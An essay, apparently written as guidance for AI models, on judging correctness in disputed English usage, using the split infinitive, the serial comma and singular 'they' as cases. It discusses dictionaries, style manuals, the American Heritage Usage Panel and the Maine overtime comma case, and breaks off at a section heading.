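# How AI Models Should Judge Correctness When Authorities Disagree, with English Usage as the Test Case

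## Who decides what counts as correct English

English usage covers the choices people make among words, spellings, punctuation marks and constructions. Most of these choices cause no argument. A usage dispute is a disagreement over whether a form that competent speakers use is correct or advisable, and people now take such disputes to AI models. For example, two colleagues planning a "bimonthly" newsletter might ask a chatbot which of them is right, because one says the word means every two months and the other has always used it to mean every two weeks.

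The model has no official ruling to look up on whether "bimonthly" means "every two months" or "twice a month," and even a single dictionary has changed its answer. David Skinner recounts in the Washington Examiner's *The Dictionary and Us* (2018) that the first edition of the American Heritage Dictionary, in 1969, included a note limiting the word to "every two months." The editors had polled writers and scholars, and 84 percent agreed with that restriction. In the second edition, in 1982, the editors dropped the note and gave both meanings.

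French speakers can appeal to the Académie française, Spanish speakers to the Real Academia Española and German speakers to a council for spelling, but English has no equivalent (Oxford University Press, 2013). Reformers have proposed an English academy since Jonathan Swift's day, but none has managed to set up one with any authority. When a student asked whether its editors helped to regulate the language, The Chicago Manual of Style's *Usage and Grammar* replied "If only!" and added that people in the United States and Britain are free to speak and write as they wish. In *Who's The Decider*, the radio hosts Barrett and Barnette told a listener that both nobody and everybody is in charge, and that people trust different authorities for different tasks.

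### Five kinds of authority

An authority on usage is a work or body that people consult to settle what is correct. The most familiar is the dictionary, whose editors collect examples of words in use and report the spellings, meanings and pronunciations they find. Kory Stamper, then a lexicographer at Merriam-Webster, told a conference of editors that the dictionary "is not the standard that sets language use" (Cook, 2016, *Lexicographers, editors converge for 'Questions & Quibbles'*). Oxford University Press tells users of the Oxford English Dictionary (OED) that the dictionary is not an arbiter of proper usage. Readers have long wanted one, though. A reviewer quoted in Examining the OED's *Language and usage* hoped in 1928 that people would use the finished dictionary as an arbiter, although it "does not set up to be" one.

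A style manual contains the rules a publisher, profession or newsroom sets for its own texts. The New Yorker, for instance, prints two dots over the second vowel in "coöperate" and "reëlect." Leaving out the dots is a mistake there, but not at a publication without that rule.

Usage guides are books, arranged by problem, that advise readers on what a careful writer should prefer when usage is disputed. Kostadinova (2018), in *Language prescriptivism*, counts more than two hundred American titles, at least thirty of them published since the turn of the century. She finds much personal opinion in them, though some authors work from evidence of actual use. *Usage guides and the Age of Prescriptivism*, a study of how the guides treat irregular verbs, describes the guides as essentially idiosyncratic. One guide's advice is therefore weak evidence of what the others recommend.

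Linguists write reference grammars to describe how the language is built. *Preliminaries* (Huddleston and Pullum, 2017), the opening chapter of *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, sets out to give the principles by which modern Standard English forms its words, phrases, clauses and sentences. Unlike a list of recorded examples, these principles also apply to sentences that nobody has written yet. Linguists who write such grammars do not believe that whatever people say is correct, a view that The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Caricaturing Descriptive Grammarians* calls a "ridiculous creed."

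A dictionary's editors may ask a panel of writers to vote on disputed sentences. The published results give readers an idea of how experienced writers will judge a form.

The two colleagues could get a different answer from each of these without the answers contradicting one another. A dictionary may list both senses of "bimonthly," a usage guide may advise against the word because readers can misunderstand it, and their employer's style manual may pick one sense. A reference grammar will not help them much, because they disagree about a word's meaning.

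Authorities of the same kind also disagree. In 1956 an English professor, Austin Dobbins, looked up ten words in two popular dictionaries. The American College Dictionary labeled "boondoggle," "corny," "frisk," "liquidate" and "pinhead" as slang, and put no label on "bonehead," "carpetbagger," "pleb," "slush fund" and "snide." Webster's New Collegiate labeled only the second five as slang.

### Description, prescription and register

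Descriptive work records how people use the language, and prescriptive work sets out how they should use it. Kostadinova defines prescriptivism more fully as the belief that language use should follow clear norms of correctness and that people should resist change. She adds that the two approaches are seldom fully separate in practice. Many eighteenth-century grammarians combined both in one book, although linguists often treat them as pure prescriptivists.

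Dictionary editors also mix recording usage with judging it. James Murray, an early editor of the OED, told a correspondent in 1911 that he was "not a judge of the language—only its historian." In the same letter, according to Murray Scriptorium's *Standards of 'correct' English*, he said that only an illiterate could have composed the word "evolenter." Even an editor who kept such opinions private would have to choose what to print. Murray once heard eminent physicists pronounce "gaseous" six ways at one meeting, but the OED recorded only two.

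The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and calls the division between prescriptive and descriptive dictionaries "almost entirely mythical." His *A new dictionary-related inquiry* (2012) argues that both kinds flag the same words, one with "erroneous" and the other with "nonstandard." Macmillan Learning's *Which Dictionary Should Your Students Use?* argues that something real was lost when dictionary makers gave up teaching people to write well, a purpose they once shared with composition courses. Both can be right, because Pinker's point is about which words carry a warning and the complaint is about how much the warning explains. For example, a reader who finds "irregardless" marked "nonstandard" learns that something is wrong with the word but not what.

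Many dictionary warnings are about register, meaning the level of formality and the setting in which a form is used. A word labeled "slang", for example, may suit a message to a friend but seem out of place in a legal brief. Two authorities who seem to contradict each other may only have different settings in mind. Region is a separate matter. In *Asking experts about language*, Steve Kleinedler, a former executive editor of the American Heritage Dictionary, told the podcast host Fogarty that "the car needs washed" is perfectly grammatical in the English of eastern Ohio and western Pennsylvania. He said his staff would describe such a form in a note without asking anyone to vote on it.

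### Disagreements over facts and over norms

The two colleagues may guess differently about how often American newspapers use "bimonthly" to mean every two weeks, but a count in a large collection of newspaper text would settle it. They may accept the count and still disagree about whether their own newsletter should use the word that way. One thinks common use is enough to make a meaning correct, while the other thinks a careful writer avoids a word that could mislead readers about the date. This is a normative disagreement, one about what people ought to do or count as correct, and it may persist even when they agree on all the facts.

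The critic Dwight Macdonald attacked *Webster's Third New International Dictionary*, published in 1961, for defining words as most people used them. If nine-tenths of Americans used a word incorrectly, he wrote, the remaining tenth would still be correct. Pinker (2012), in *False Fronts in the Language Wars*, objects that Macdonald never said what criterion would make them correct. A survey of usage could not have settled the disagreement, because Macdonald's claim already assumed that the majority could be against him.

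Pinker himself holds that rules of proper usage are conventions, which people follow because others do, even though another practice would have worked as well. Americans, for example, drive on the right. The right side is no better than the left, but it is still a fact that a driver in Ohio should keep to it. The spelling "school" is also a convention, and the Government of Canada's *The Dictionary* (2006) notes that "skule" would become correct if most English speakers wrote it that way. A model can therefore answer many questions about correctness by stating, as a fact, what the current convention is.

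Usage disputes arise where the community has not settled on one practice, or where some members reject the practice that others have settled on. Evidence does not always end these disputes, perhaps partly because they concern more than words. The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, in an essay quoted in Language Hat's *American Heritage*, wrote that they are always "proxy wars" over vices such as pretension and foggy thinking. That seems too strong for a word like "bimonthly," since a reader who misunderstands it can miss a deadline.

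### The American Heritage Usage Panel

In Skinner's view, the American Heritage Dictionary's Usage Panel came closer than any other body to being an English academy. The publisher James Parton had tried to buy Merriam-Webster while critics were denouncing *Webster's Third* for its reluctance to pass judgment. When that failed, he started his own dictionary, and its editor, William Morris, thought of polling distinguished users of the language. The first ballot went out in 1964. The 105 original members included the poets Langston Hughes and Marianne Moore, the novelist Katherine Anne Porter and several of the critics who had attacked *Webster's Third*. Only 11 were women, and only six were under fifty.

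Later editors recruited members from a wider range of regions, kinds of writing and political views. The Stanford University News Service reported that Nunberg sent questionnaires to 173 members for the third edition, published in 1992. The last list of members, in the American Heritage Dictionary's *The Usage Panel*, has nearly two hundred names, including the novelist Margaret Atwood, the crossword editor Will Shortz and the linguist Deborah Tannen. Kleinedler told TIME that members rarely left the panel before they died.

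The first panelists worked through about 600 items in alphabetical order, over several questionnaires. In later decades the editors sent one ballot of test sentences a year, and members marked each sentence acceptable or unacceptable. A new member described his first ballot in the Los Angeles Times' *Word For Word*. One question was whether a "deceptively shallow" pool is shallower than it looks, deeper than it looks, or possibly either. Kleinedler told Fogarty that unless a question specified casual or formal speech, members were to say whether they would use the form in edited prose. If the editors found that a sentence was ambiguous, or that members might be objecting to something else in it, they rewrote it and asked again the next year. Skinner, who joined the panel in 2004, constantly had this difficulty. One ballot asked whether members of the League of Women Voters could be "manning"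 a registration desk, and he could imagine accepting the word there only as mockery.

A panel percentage is the share of a selected group of accomplished writers who accepted a form in a particular sentence in a particular year. It does not measure how often people use the form or what the general public thinks of it. *Dictionary notes suggest grammar usage, acceptability* (Mejia, 2012) quotes the linguist Anne Curzan, a panel member, as saying, "It's not that we on the panel are right." She said the votes give readers a sense of how others might judge their language. Pinker, who chaired the panel from 2008, gives it more authority. He holds that it represents the community for whom careful writers write, and that no authority on usage is higher than that community. But the editors handpicked the members, so even a reader who accepts Pinker's premise has to ask how well they represented everyone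 else.

Small differences deserve little weight. Kleinedler told Fogarty that a gap between 86 and 74 percent approval was not statistically valid. If two hundred people were drawn at random for each question, a gap of 12 points would be about three times its standard error and would normally count as statistically significant. His caution is still sound because that calculation doesn't account for hand-picked members or a distracting test sentence.

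Some votes reflected unfamiliarity with a word rather than an opinion of it. The panel once rejected "sexism" by 57 percent because, an editor at the dictionary explained, the members did not know what it meant. Votes also go out of date, sometimes quickly. Approval of the verb "bus," as in busing children to school, rose from 48 percent in 1965 to 91 percent in 1970, but the dictionary still did not reflect the change four years later. Approval of the verb "contact" rose more slowly, from 34 percent in 1969 to 65 percent in 1988 and 94 percent in 2004. Many of the 1969 voters had retired or died by then, so the rise combines changes of mind with changes of membership.

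The panel had less say over the dictionary than its publicity implied. The scholar Thomas Creswell counted 502 usage notes in the 1971 printing. The editors wrote all of them, and 226 reported the panel's opinions. Members were still receiving ballots in September 2017, when Michigan Public's *Is your cohort a group effort or a one-person show?* (2017) described questions on "cohort" and "hoi polloi." The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, closed the panel on February 1, 2018, citing falling demand for print dictionaries. A model that writes "most of the Usage Panel accepts" a form is therefore wrong to use the present tense.

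### Calibration about consensus

Calibration about consensus means stating accurately how much authorities agree. It is a different skill from calibration in forecasting, which requires that events called 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. In the dictionary's first edition, 99 percent of the panel rejected "between you and I", so a speaker who calls the phrase disputed understates the agreement. The panel divided 55 to 45 over "boast" in the sense of having something to be proud of, as when a college boasts a fine auditorium, and calling that question settled would overstate the agreement.

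False certainty means presenting one side of a live dispute as settled fact. Telling a student in 1969 that good writers all agreed about "boast" was an example. False balance means presenting a lopsided or settled question as evenly divided, and a teacher could do this without saying anything untrue. "Some writers accept this and others reject it" was accurate for both "boast" and "between you and I," but only one percent of writers accepted "between you and I," so the sentence is misleading there because it leaves out the proportions.

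How far authorities agree is also separate from how confident a model should be that its answer is true. In the vote on "boast," 55 percent of the panel took one side, and a model can be almost certain that the panel split nearly evenly because the editors published the result. If it reports the split as "I'm not certain whether this is correct," the user will mistake a known division of opinion for a gap in the model's knowledge and may look for a ruling that does not exist. On an obscure point, a model may have information from only one usage guide, whose author condemns a form in the strongest terms. It can then be confident about what that author wrote, but it has almost no grounds for saying what the other authorities think.

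## The split infinitive, a rule that most authorities have dropped

A split infinitive has a word or phrase, usually an adverb, between "to" and the verb. The best-known example is "to boldly go," from the opening of *Star Trek*. Many people learned at school that this is a mistake, and some now ask a chatbot whether it is. The model can draw on dozens of usage guides that discuss the question, but these go back to the 1850s, and recent authors mostly accept what the early ones condemned.

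### Where the rule came from

Published examples of split infinitives date from the fourteenth century, but historians of English know of no objection before the nineteenth. In 1803 the American John Comly told his readers to write "patiently to wait" instead of "to patiently wait." An anonymous magazine contributor proposed the rule in 1834, apparently unaware that anyone had stated it before. The name "split infinitive" appeared around 1890.

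Henry Alford, the Dean of Canterbury, brought the objection to split infinitives to a wide public in the 1860s. When a correspondent wrote to him defending "to scientifically illustrate," Alford answered in *A Plea for the Queen's English* that the practice was "entirely unknown to English speakers and writers." The linguist Geoffrey Pullum, co-author of *The Cambridge Grammar*, points out on a University of Edinburgh page that the correspondent was an English speaker who used it. Pullum also reports that a search of two late nineteenth-century novels picked at random, *The Red Badge of Courage* and *Dracula*, found several split infinitives in each, including "to utterly stamp him out."

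People who reject the rule often explain it as an imitation of Latin, in which an infinitive is a single word and cannot be split. The Dictionary.com entry for *split infinitive* gives this explanation, as did an Oxford dictionary quoted in The Independent. Some later opponents of the split infinitive did compare English with Latin, but Alford, in the paragraph that Pullum reprints in full, appeals only to what English speakers do. A model should therefore be wary of telling users that the rule came from Latin, even when an authority that is right to reject the rule says so.

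Most American guides of the nineteenth century told readers to avoid split infinitives, but dissent began early. Kostadinova quotes one author who wrote in 1898 that splitting an infinitive broke no rule of grammar, and another who saw no reason in 1910 to keep an adverb out of an infinitive if it made the meaning clearer. In England, the Fowler brothers were calling the rule a "curious superstition" by 1907. On LawProse, the usage writer Bryan Garner cites a 1932 judgment that teachers who condemned the form arbitrarily were wasting their time and their pupils'. In LawProse's *Garner's Usage Tip of the Day*, he cites a 1957 complaint that the rule had caused "a great deal of bad writing" by people trying to write well.

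### Kostadinova's count of the guides

A list of quotations cannot show how common each opinion was, because its compiler chooses what to include. Kostadinova instead collected 70 American usage guides published between 1847 and 2014. Forty came from a database at Leiden University, and the other thirty came from a library catalogue and digital collections such as HathiTrust and Google Books. The three most comprehensive earlier studies had used ten, fourteen and eighteen guides. She gave one of three labels to each of the 281 entries on six disputed points of usage.

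An entry is "acceptable" if its author approves of the form and "unacceptable" if the author rejects it in every context. It is "restricted" if the author reports conflicting opinions, gives no verdict, or accepts the form only in some social settings, such as informal speech. Entries on the split infinitive often include warnings against awkward ones. An author who gives such a warning but approves of the form still counts as accepting it, because the warning is about the sentence rather than the social setting. "Acceptable" therefore means that the author doesn't consider the form an error, even if they don't always recommend it.

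Of the 70 guides, 52 discussed the split infinitive, in 59 entries. Kostadinova found these entries spread fairly evenly over the three labels. She also counted 74 approving and 84 disapproving expressions in them. By both measures, the authorities seem divided.

She then tested whether the verdicts had changed over time, using multinomial logistic regression. This method estimates how the odds of one label against another vary with the year of publication. (If "acceptable" is twice as likely as "unacceptable," the odds are 2.) For the split infinitive her estimates give this equation, with a natural logarithm:

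log (odds of "acceptable" over "unacceptable") = −183.4 + 0.094 × year

The odds of "acceptable" over "unacceptable" grow by a factor of 1.098 a year, or about 2.5 per decade. The odds of "restricted" over "unacceptable" also grow, by a factor of 1.058 a year, or about 1.8 per decade. Both trends are statistically significant. According to the equation, "acceptable" overtook "unacceptable" in the 1950s.

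Fifty-nine entries are too few to estimate the pace precisely. Given the standard error, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 4 times per decade, but the direction is much more certain. The same method found no significant change for non-literal "literally," so the authors had not simply grown lenient about everything.

### Why the even split misleads

Suppose that 20 guides from before 1920 discuss a form and 18 of them reject it, while 20 guides from after 1980 discuss it and 18 accept it. These numbers are invented, but the real ones moved in the same direction. The combined total is 20 guides for the form and 20 against, which looks like an even division even though nine-tenths of the guides in each period agreed.

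Kostadinova concludes that the lack of consensus is especially striking for the split infinitive. This is accurate for a collection of guides that spans 167 years, but it would be wrong as a description of current advice, because she also finds that twenty-first-century guides mostly accept the form.

A language model could give old usage guides the same weight as recent ones even if it never counted them. It learns from text of many periods, and guides whose copyright has expired are often easier to find online than recent ones. It might then create a false balance by telling a user that experts are divided over split infinitives.

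Sorting the guides by publication date may help, but the dates can mislead. *The Elements of Style* goes back to 1918 and is still widely read. As quoted in UCSB Geography's *To Boldly Go and Split an Infinitive*, it tells writers to avoid split infinitives unless they want unusual stress on the adverb, but also says that some infinitives "seem to improve on being split." Someone who dated that advice by the latest printing would mistake an old opinion for a new one. Even Kostadinova, who preferred first editions, could not obtain them for 15 of her 70 guides.

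Some recent books keep the old rule. Martínková's *Grammatical History of the Split Infinitive* cites a 2011 business English textbook that still treats the form as unacceptable. A model should therefore say that most current authorities accept split infinitives, not that all do.

### Where grammarians and editors stand

Pullum argues that the split infinitive is grammatical because "to" is a separate word that marks the verb phrase after it, not part of the verb. English verb phrases can begin with an adverb, as in the command "Really be careful!" No rule requires a verb phrase to start with its verb when "to" comes before it, so "to really succeed" is an ordinary combination of "to" and "really succeed." He writes on the University of Edinburgh page that even the name "split infinitive" is a mistake, because there is no single unit to split.

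The Chicago Manual of Style, the main American manual for book publishing, no longer objects to split infinitives. Its *Split Infinitives* dates the change to the thirteenth edition, in 1983. When the editors of a Buddhist magazine asked about a related rule, against putting adverbs inside verb phrases, the manual used a split infinitive in its reply, which said there was no reason "to arbitrarily avoid" that placement.

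Newspaper advice has been more guarded. Around 2016 the Associated Press stylebook told journalists to avoid "awkward constructions" that split infinitives, according to Language Log's *The "split verb rule"*. The post objects that the qualification makes the advice almost meaningless. Readers can also take the advice as a warning against awkwardness, which many supporters of the split infinitive would endorse. A model that said the Associated Press banned split infinitives would overstate this advice.

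Counting endorsements can overstate how much authorities agree. The Independent quotes the Oxford dictionary as calling the principle of allowing split infinitives "broadly accepted as both normal and useful." The University of Texas' *It's okay to split infinitives* quotes the same words from the *Oxford A–Z Guide to English Usage*. Since both books are from Oxford and use the same wording, they are hardly two independent opinions.

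The American Heritage Usage Panel's acceptance of split infinitives varied widely by sentence. In figures published in 1996, 87 percent of members accepted "We expect our output to more than double in a year," where "more than" cannot be moved. They divided evenly over "I expect him to completely and utterly fail." More than three-quarters rejected "to gradually, systematically, and economically relieve the burden." Members applying the old rule would have rejected all three. Most seem to have objected to long interruptions, and some may have disliked "completely and utterly" wherever it stood. Quoting only the even vote would make the panel look divided over split infinitives in general.

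### Whether readers still object

The best remaining reason to avoid the split infinitive is that some readers think it is wrong. A writer gains little from being right about grammar if an examiner marks the sentence down. For years The Economist's style guide called the ban pointless but told writers to observe it anyway, because breaking it annoyed so many people.

Kostadinova has some evidence on how many people notice split infinitives. She asked 79 speakers of American English to rate sentences for acceptability, correctness, quality and how educated they sounded, and then to name any words that had affected their ratings. One sentence described a therapy shown "to significantly reduce the risks of heart attacks and strokes." About 4 percent of respondents, roughly three people, mentioned a split infinitive, while more than 80 percent mentioned "ain't." The two formal sentences with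 split infinitives also received some of the most favorable ratings in the survey.

She also compared split and unsplit versions of one informal sentence and found no significant difference in the ratings. That result is weak, because neither version had a subject and many respondents complained that it was missing. The survey also measured what people noticed, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who would recite the rule if asked could easily miss the split in "to significantly reduce."

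Readers often see split infinitives. In a large collection of American texts from 1990 to 2012, Kostadinova counted about 131,000 infinitives modified by a single adverb ending in "-ly," and 31 percent of them were split. The proportion has risen since the 1940s. She leaves open whether the guides' growing tolerance encouraged the rise, followed it or had nothing to do with it. Since most of the infinitives she counted were not split, a model has no reason to recommend splitting as the normal choice.

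The people who object to split infinitives may be few, but some of them have power over a text. Pullum writes that many copy editors, particularly in the United States, still believe in the rule. Teachers and examiners can enforce it too. The risk of splitting an infinitive depends much more on who will read the text than on how many people dislike the form.

Avoiding a split can also change a sentence's meaning. Kostadinova cites a pair of sentences that the grammarian George Curme published in 1927. "He failed to completely understand it" suggests that he understood part of it, while "He failed completely to understand it" suggests that he understood nothing. Other splits can be avoided without changing the meaning, as when "Pedestrians are warned to not cross the street" becomes "Pedestrians are warned not to cross the street." A column published by Oxford University Press (2008) singles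 out the first version as a kind of split that was far from common even in the 1980s.

Readers' objections are therefore a reason to move the adverb when a particular reader is likely to mind and the new order is just as clear, but not a reason to tell anyone that the original was an error. The Economist came close to this position in 2018. It still advised writers to try to avoid split infinitives, but to use one if moving the adverb would spoil the rhythm, change the meaning or put the emphasis in the wrong place.

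### An accurate answer

Suppose a user is writing a report for a new client and asks whether "to significantly reduce costs" is wrong. If the client's own style manual bans split infinitives, the model should say so first, because that settles what to write in this report. Otherwise it could answer:

> No, it's standard English. Many older guides said never to put an adverb between "to" and a verb, but most current guides, including *The Chicago Manual of Style*, accept it. Some editors and teachers still object. If you think your client might object too, you could write "to reduce costs significantly", which means the same thing.

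## The serial comma, where style manuals give opposite rules

The serial comma, also called the Oxford comma, is the comma before "and," "or" or "nor" at the end of a list of three or more items. It appears in "red, white, and blue" but not in "red, white and blue." Manuals in use today give opposite rules for it, so sorting the guides by date does not resolve the disagreement, as it mostly does for split infinitives.

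### What the manuals require

The University of Chicago Press requires the comma. CMOS Shop Talk's *Oxford, Chicago, and the Serial Comma* (2020), a post on the Chicago manual's blog, traces the rule from the first edition, in 1906, to the current eighteenth. In The Chicago Manual of Style's *Commas*, a page of answers to readers, the editors nevertheless call the comma optional in English, since some mainstream guides do without it. When a reader argued for leaving it out of "Jim, Barbara and their aunt," they replied that the comma was a default, and that editors should apply the manual's guidelines "with judgment and flexibility."

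In the versions that trade publications quote, the Associated Press (AP) rule has always required the serial comma in some series, though many people believe that AP bans it. *Serial Killer* (2009), a language column in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, printed the rule in full. Under that rule, "The flag is red, white and blue" has no final comma, but "orange juice, toast, and ham and eggs" needs one because an item contains its own "and." A series of long phrases also needs one. PRNEWS's *How to Use Oxford Commas, per AP Style* gives a newer wording, under which journalists omit the comma in "most simple series" and include it wherever the meaning could otherwise be unclear.

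British newspapers also mostly leave out the serial comma. The Guardian's style guide gives "ham, eggs and chips" as a list that does not need one, but allows it where it helps the reader. The Times tells its writers to avoid it.

Oxford University Press uses the serial comma, and its manual, *New Hart's Rules* (2014), describes this as the press's practice for a century, in a passage that CMOS Shop Talk reprints. The University of Oxford, which the press belongs to, tells its own staff to leave the comma out unless it prevents confusion. The *Punctuation* page of its staff style guide gives "He took French, Spanish, and Maths GCSEs" as an example of what not to write. The University of Oxford (2026) updated the guide in May, so the rule is current. The university's *Style guide introduction* explains that the guide is not written for outsiders and that the press's manuals have a different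 purpose. If a model tells someone to follow "Oxford style," that person therefore still won't know whether to use the comma.

### Why examples do not settle it

People who favor the serial comma usually cite a sentence that is misleading without it. PRNEWS has "I love my parents, Serena Williams and Bob Marley," which seems to say that Williams and Marley are the parents. A comma after "Williams" removes that reading. But if "parents" is changed to "mother," adding the comma creates an ambiguity, because "I love my mother, Serena Williams, and Bob Marley" could mean that Serena Williams is the speaker's mother. Without the serial comma, that sentence can only be a list of three people.

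This happens because commas both separate the items in a list and set off a phrase that renames the noun before it, as in "my boss, Tom, called." In the first sentence, "Serena Williams and Bob Marley" could together rename "parents," and the serial comma prevents that reading by separating the two names. In the second, "Serena Williams" alone could rename "mother," and the serial comma allows that reading because it supplies the closing comma such a phrase needs.

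Some sentences are unclear with or without the serial comma. "I had dinner with Ana, a nurse and a violinist" may describe one dinner guest or three. With a comma after "nurse," it may describe two or three. Moving Ana to the end of the list solves the problem under any manual's rule.

Bryan Garner, in *Garner's Modern English Usage* (2016), thinks the question is easy, because leaving the comma out may cause ambiguities "whereas including it never will." The sentence about the mother is a counterexample. The comma may still prevent more misreadings than it causes, but to show that, someone would have to count both kinds in real texts, because invented sentences can't show which kind is more common.

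The manuals' rules conflict over lists like "red, white and blue," which are clear with or without the serial comma. The examples also fail to illustrate this conflict, because AP's rule already calls for a comma in the sentence about the parents, and Chicago's editors ask for flexibility where a comma would mislead.

### The Maine overtime case

In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), a federal appeals court had to decide what a list meant without a serial comma. "For want of a comma, we have this case," Judge Barron wrote. Delivery drivers for a dairy in Maine had sued for unpaid overtime. State law required overtime pay after 40 hours a week, but it exempted the "canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, packing for shipment or distribution" of perishable foods, farm produce, and meat and fish.

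The drivers distributed food but did not pack it. If "distribution" was a separate item on the list, the exemption covered them and the company owed them no overtime. If the last item was packing, whether for shipment or for distribution, the exemption did not apply. Both sides accepted that a comma after "shipment" would have made the company's reading clear, so the drivers' case depended on the comma being missing.

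The company attributed the missing comma to Maine's manual for drafting laws, which tells drafters not to put one before the last item in a series. The state's statutes consistently leave it out. The company also pointed out that, on the drivers' reading, the list has no "or" before its last item. The drivers replied that all the undisputed activities on the list end in "-ing," while "distribution," like "shipment," does not. They added that the same manual warns drafters to be careful when an item has a modifier.

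In March 2017 the appeals court reversed a lower court's ruling for the company and sent the case back. Barron found the wording ambiguous, and neither the exemption's purpose nor its history resolved it. He adopted the drivers' reading because Maine's courts read unclear wage and hour laws liberally, to further their purpose of protecting workers.

The case is good evidence that leaving out the comma can make a list unclear and cause costly confusion, but not that leaving it out is incorrect. The drafters had followed the general rule in their state's practice, and the court did not hold that they had made an error of English. Barron did praise the comma's "clarifying virtues" and cited an analysis that found only seven states, including Maine, whose legislatures prohibit it or do not require it. But he resolved the ambiguity with a principle about wage laws, so the same words in a law without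 that principle might have had the opposite result.

The missing comma also meant less in Maine than it would have elsewhere, because Maine's drafters usually left the serial comma out. In a book from a press that always uses it, its absence after "shipment" would strongly suggest that "packing for shipment or distribution" was one item. How much a reader can infer from a comma depends partly on what other writers in the same setting do.

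### Lewis on convention

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis worked out what makes a practice a convention. He began with coordination problems, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose and more than one combination of choices would work. If a phone call drops, for example, it hardly matters which person calls back, as long as one does and the other waits.

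In Lewis's final definition, a regularity R in how the members of a population P behave in a recurring situation S is a convention if and only if five conditions hold in almost any instance of S among them, and it is common knowledge in P that they do:

1. Almost everyone conforms to R.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform to R.
3. Almost everyone has approximately the same preferences about all possible combinations of actions.
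4. Almost everyone prefers any one more person to conform to R, on condition that almost everyone does.
5. Almost everyone would prefer any one more person to conform to R′, on condition that almost everyone conformed to R′.

Here R′ is a possible alternative to R, and almost no one could follow both at once. Common knowledge means, roughly, that everyone has reason to believe the conditions hold, reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it, and so on.

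At a press that follows Chicago style, P is the writers and editors, S is punctuating a simple list, R is adding the serial comma and R′ is leaving it out. Almost everyone there adds the comma and expects colleagues to do the same. They care more about consistency than about their own punctuation preferences, so they want the next author to add it too. If the press had always left the comma out, they would want the next author to leave it out. They all have the manual and know the others do too. "Tom, Dick and Harry" is therefore a mistake in that press's books, and a model can say so as a fact.

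A convention does not need a written rule. The printers who worked from Oxford's in-house rules of 1902 took the serial comma for granted. CMOS Shop Talk found that the rules did not mention the comma, although the booklet used it. An example with the comma first appeared among the rules in July 1905.

A house rule can also fail to meet Lewis's definition of a convention. If the copy editors add the comma only to keep their jobs, they might go on adding it even if everyone else stopped. The rule would then fail the fifth condition and be an order rather than a convention. It would still determine what is correct in that house's texts, so a model does not need to know which kind of rule it is.

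English as a whole has no correct answer on the serial comma, even though each house does. The first condition fails for both practices because almost all writers of English would have to follow the same one, and they don't. CJR reported that a majority of usage authorities favored the comma, but that is far from almost everyone who writes English. The fourth condition is doubtful too. Drivers who follow different rules about which side of the road to use will crash, but a newspaper editor has little reason to care whether novels have serial commas.

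That conclusion applies only to the last comma in a simple list. Almost everyone puts a comma after "red" in "red, white and blue," so a model can call "red white and blue" a mistake in ordinary prose without asking which manual the writer follows.

### Answering within a named standard

An answer within a named standard says what is correct according to a stated authority. Chicago's editors take this approach with their own readers. CMOS Shop Talk's *Chicago Style Workout 1* (2016), a comma quiz, warns experts in other styles that an answer can differ from Chicago's without being "wrong"; the difference "just means it isn't Chicago style."

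Suppose a press officer whose employer follows AP style asks a model whether "We serve soup, salad, and bread" is correct. The model could answer:

> AP style leaves out the last comma in a simple list, as in "We serve soup, salad and bread." Chicago style would keep it.

The first sentence answers the question. The second may stop the press officer from "correcting" a colleague who is writing a book. If the model had said only that the comma was wrong, it would have sounded more certain than it should. "It's a matter of preference" would be true of English in general but unhelpful to this user, whose employer has already chosen a rule. Developers' published rules for their models allow two-sentence answers like this one.

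An answer can name a standard and still be wrong. For example, "AP style never uses the serial comma" is false. Manuals also change between editions, as the AP's wording did. If a model does not know what the current edition requires, it should say so and suggest checking the manual.

### When the user names no standard

The user's own text is usually the best clue to which rule to follow. If nine of the ten simple lists in a report omit the serial comma, the tenth probably has it by accident. Before deleting it, the model should check that the tenth really is a simple list, because a writer who normally omits the comma may have added it on purpose in "soup, salad, and bread and butter."

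The kind of publication is the next best clue. A news story probably should not have the comma, and an academic book from an American press probably should. This guess can still be wrong, as with CJR, which writes about journalism but chose to follow magazines rather than newspapers and use the comma.

Country is a weaker clue to which rule applies. According to the University of Sussex's *The Listing Comma*, British writers do not usually put a comma before "and" in a list, while Americans regularly do. But a model that went by country alone would be wrong about Oxford University Press, which is British and uses the comma, and the Associated Press, which is American and omits it in simple lists.

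Whichever clue the model uses, it should tell the user what it assumed, so that a user who follows a different manual can object. A short note is enough, such as "I left out the last comma in each list, to match the rest of your report."

If the user has asked about a single sentence and there are no clues about which style to follow, the model can say that both versions are correct and that the user should pick one and keep to it. CJR also lets writers without a manual choose, but tells them to use the comma if there is any chance of ambiguity. That advice doesn't always work, because the comma is what makes the sentence about Serena Williams and the speaker's mother ambiguous, so rewording is safer.

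Asking the user is worthwhile when a wrong guess would be tedious to undo. If someone wants a 300-page manuscript punctuated for a publisher they haven't named, the model should first ask which style the publisher follows.

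## Singular they, where authorities changed their rulings at different times

Singular "they" refers to one person, as in "Someone left their umbrella." Style manuals still give opposite rules for the serial comma, but the major American ones have moved toward accepting singular "they," though in different years and for different uses of the word. An answer taken from a reliable manual can therefore be out of date, or right about one use and wrong about another.

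### Three uses

In the oldest use, called generic, "they" refers back to a word that identifies no particular person, such as "everyone," "someone" or "a person," as in "Everyone returned to their seats." The second use is for a particular person whose gender the writer does not know or does not want to reveal, as in "We thank the anonymous reviewer for their helpful comments." The third is for a known person who is nonbinary, meaning they identify as neither male nor female. Grammarphobia's *Nonbinary thinking* (2017), a post on a usage blog, gives the example "Robin says they are coming to the lunch meeting."

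The first two uses overlap, since the "someone" who left an umbrella is a real person, and many manuals cover both in one rule. The nonbinary use is easier to distinguish, but people still confuse it with the others. After the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster added the nonbinary sense in 2019, a reader asked Chicago's editors for their position now that the dictionary had "legitimized" singular "they." The editors replied in The Chicago Manual of Style's *Pronouns* that there were two uses. They already agreed with Merriam-Webster about the nonbinary use but still advised against the generic one in formal writing.

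Specialists make this mistake too. A Columbia Journalism Review column (2016) reported that the Washington Post was limiting singular "they" to people who did not want to be identified with a specific gender. The Post's memo, quoted by Poynter (2015), also permitted it in sentences such as "Everyone has their own opinion about the traditional grammar rule" if rewording was impossible or hopelessly awkward.

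### How the rulings changed

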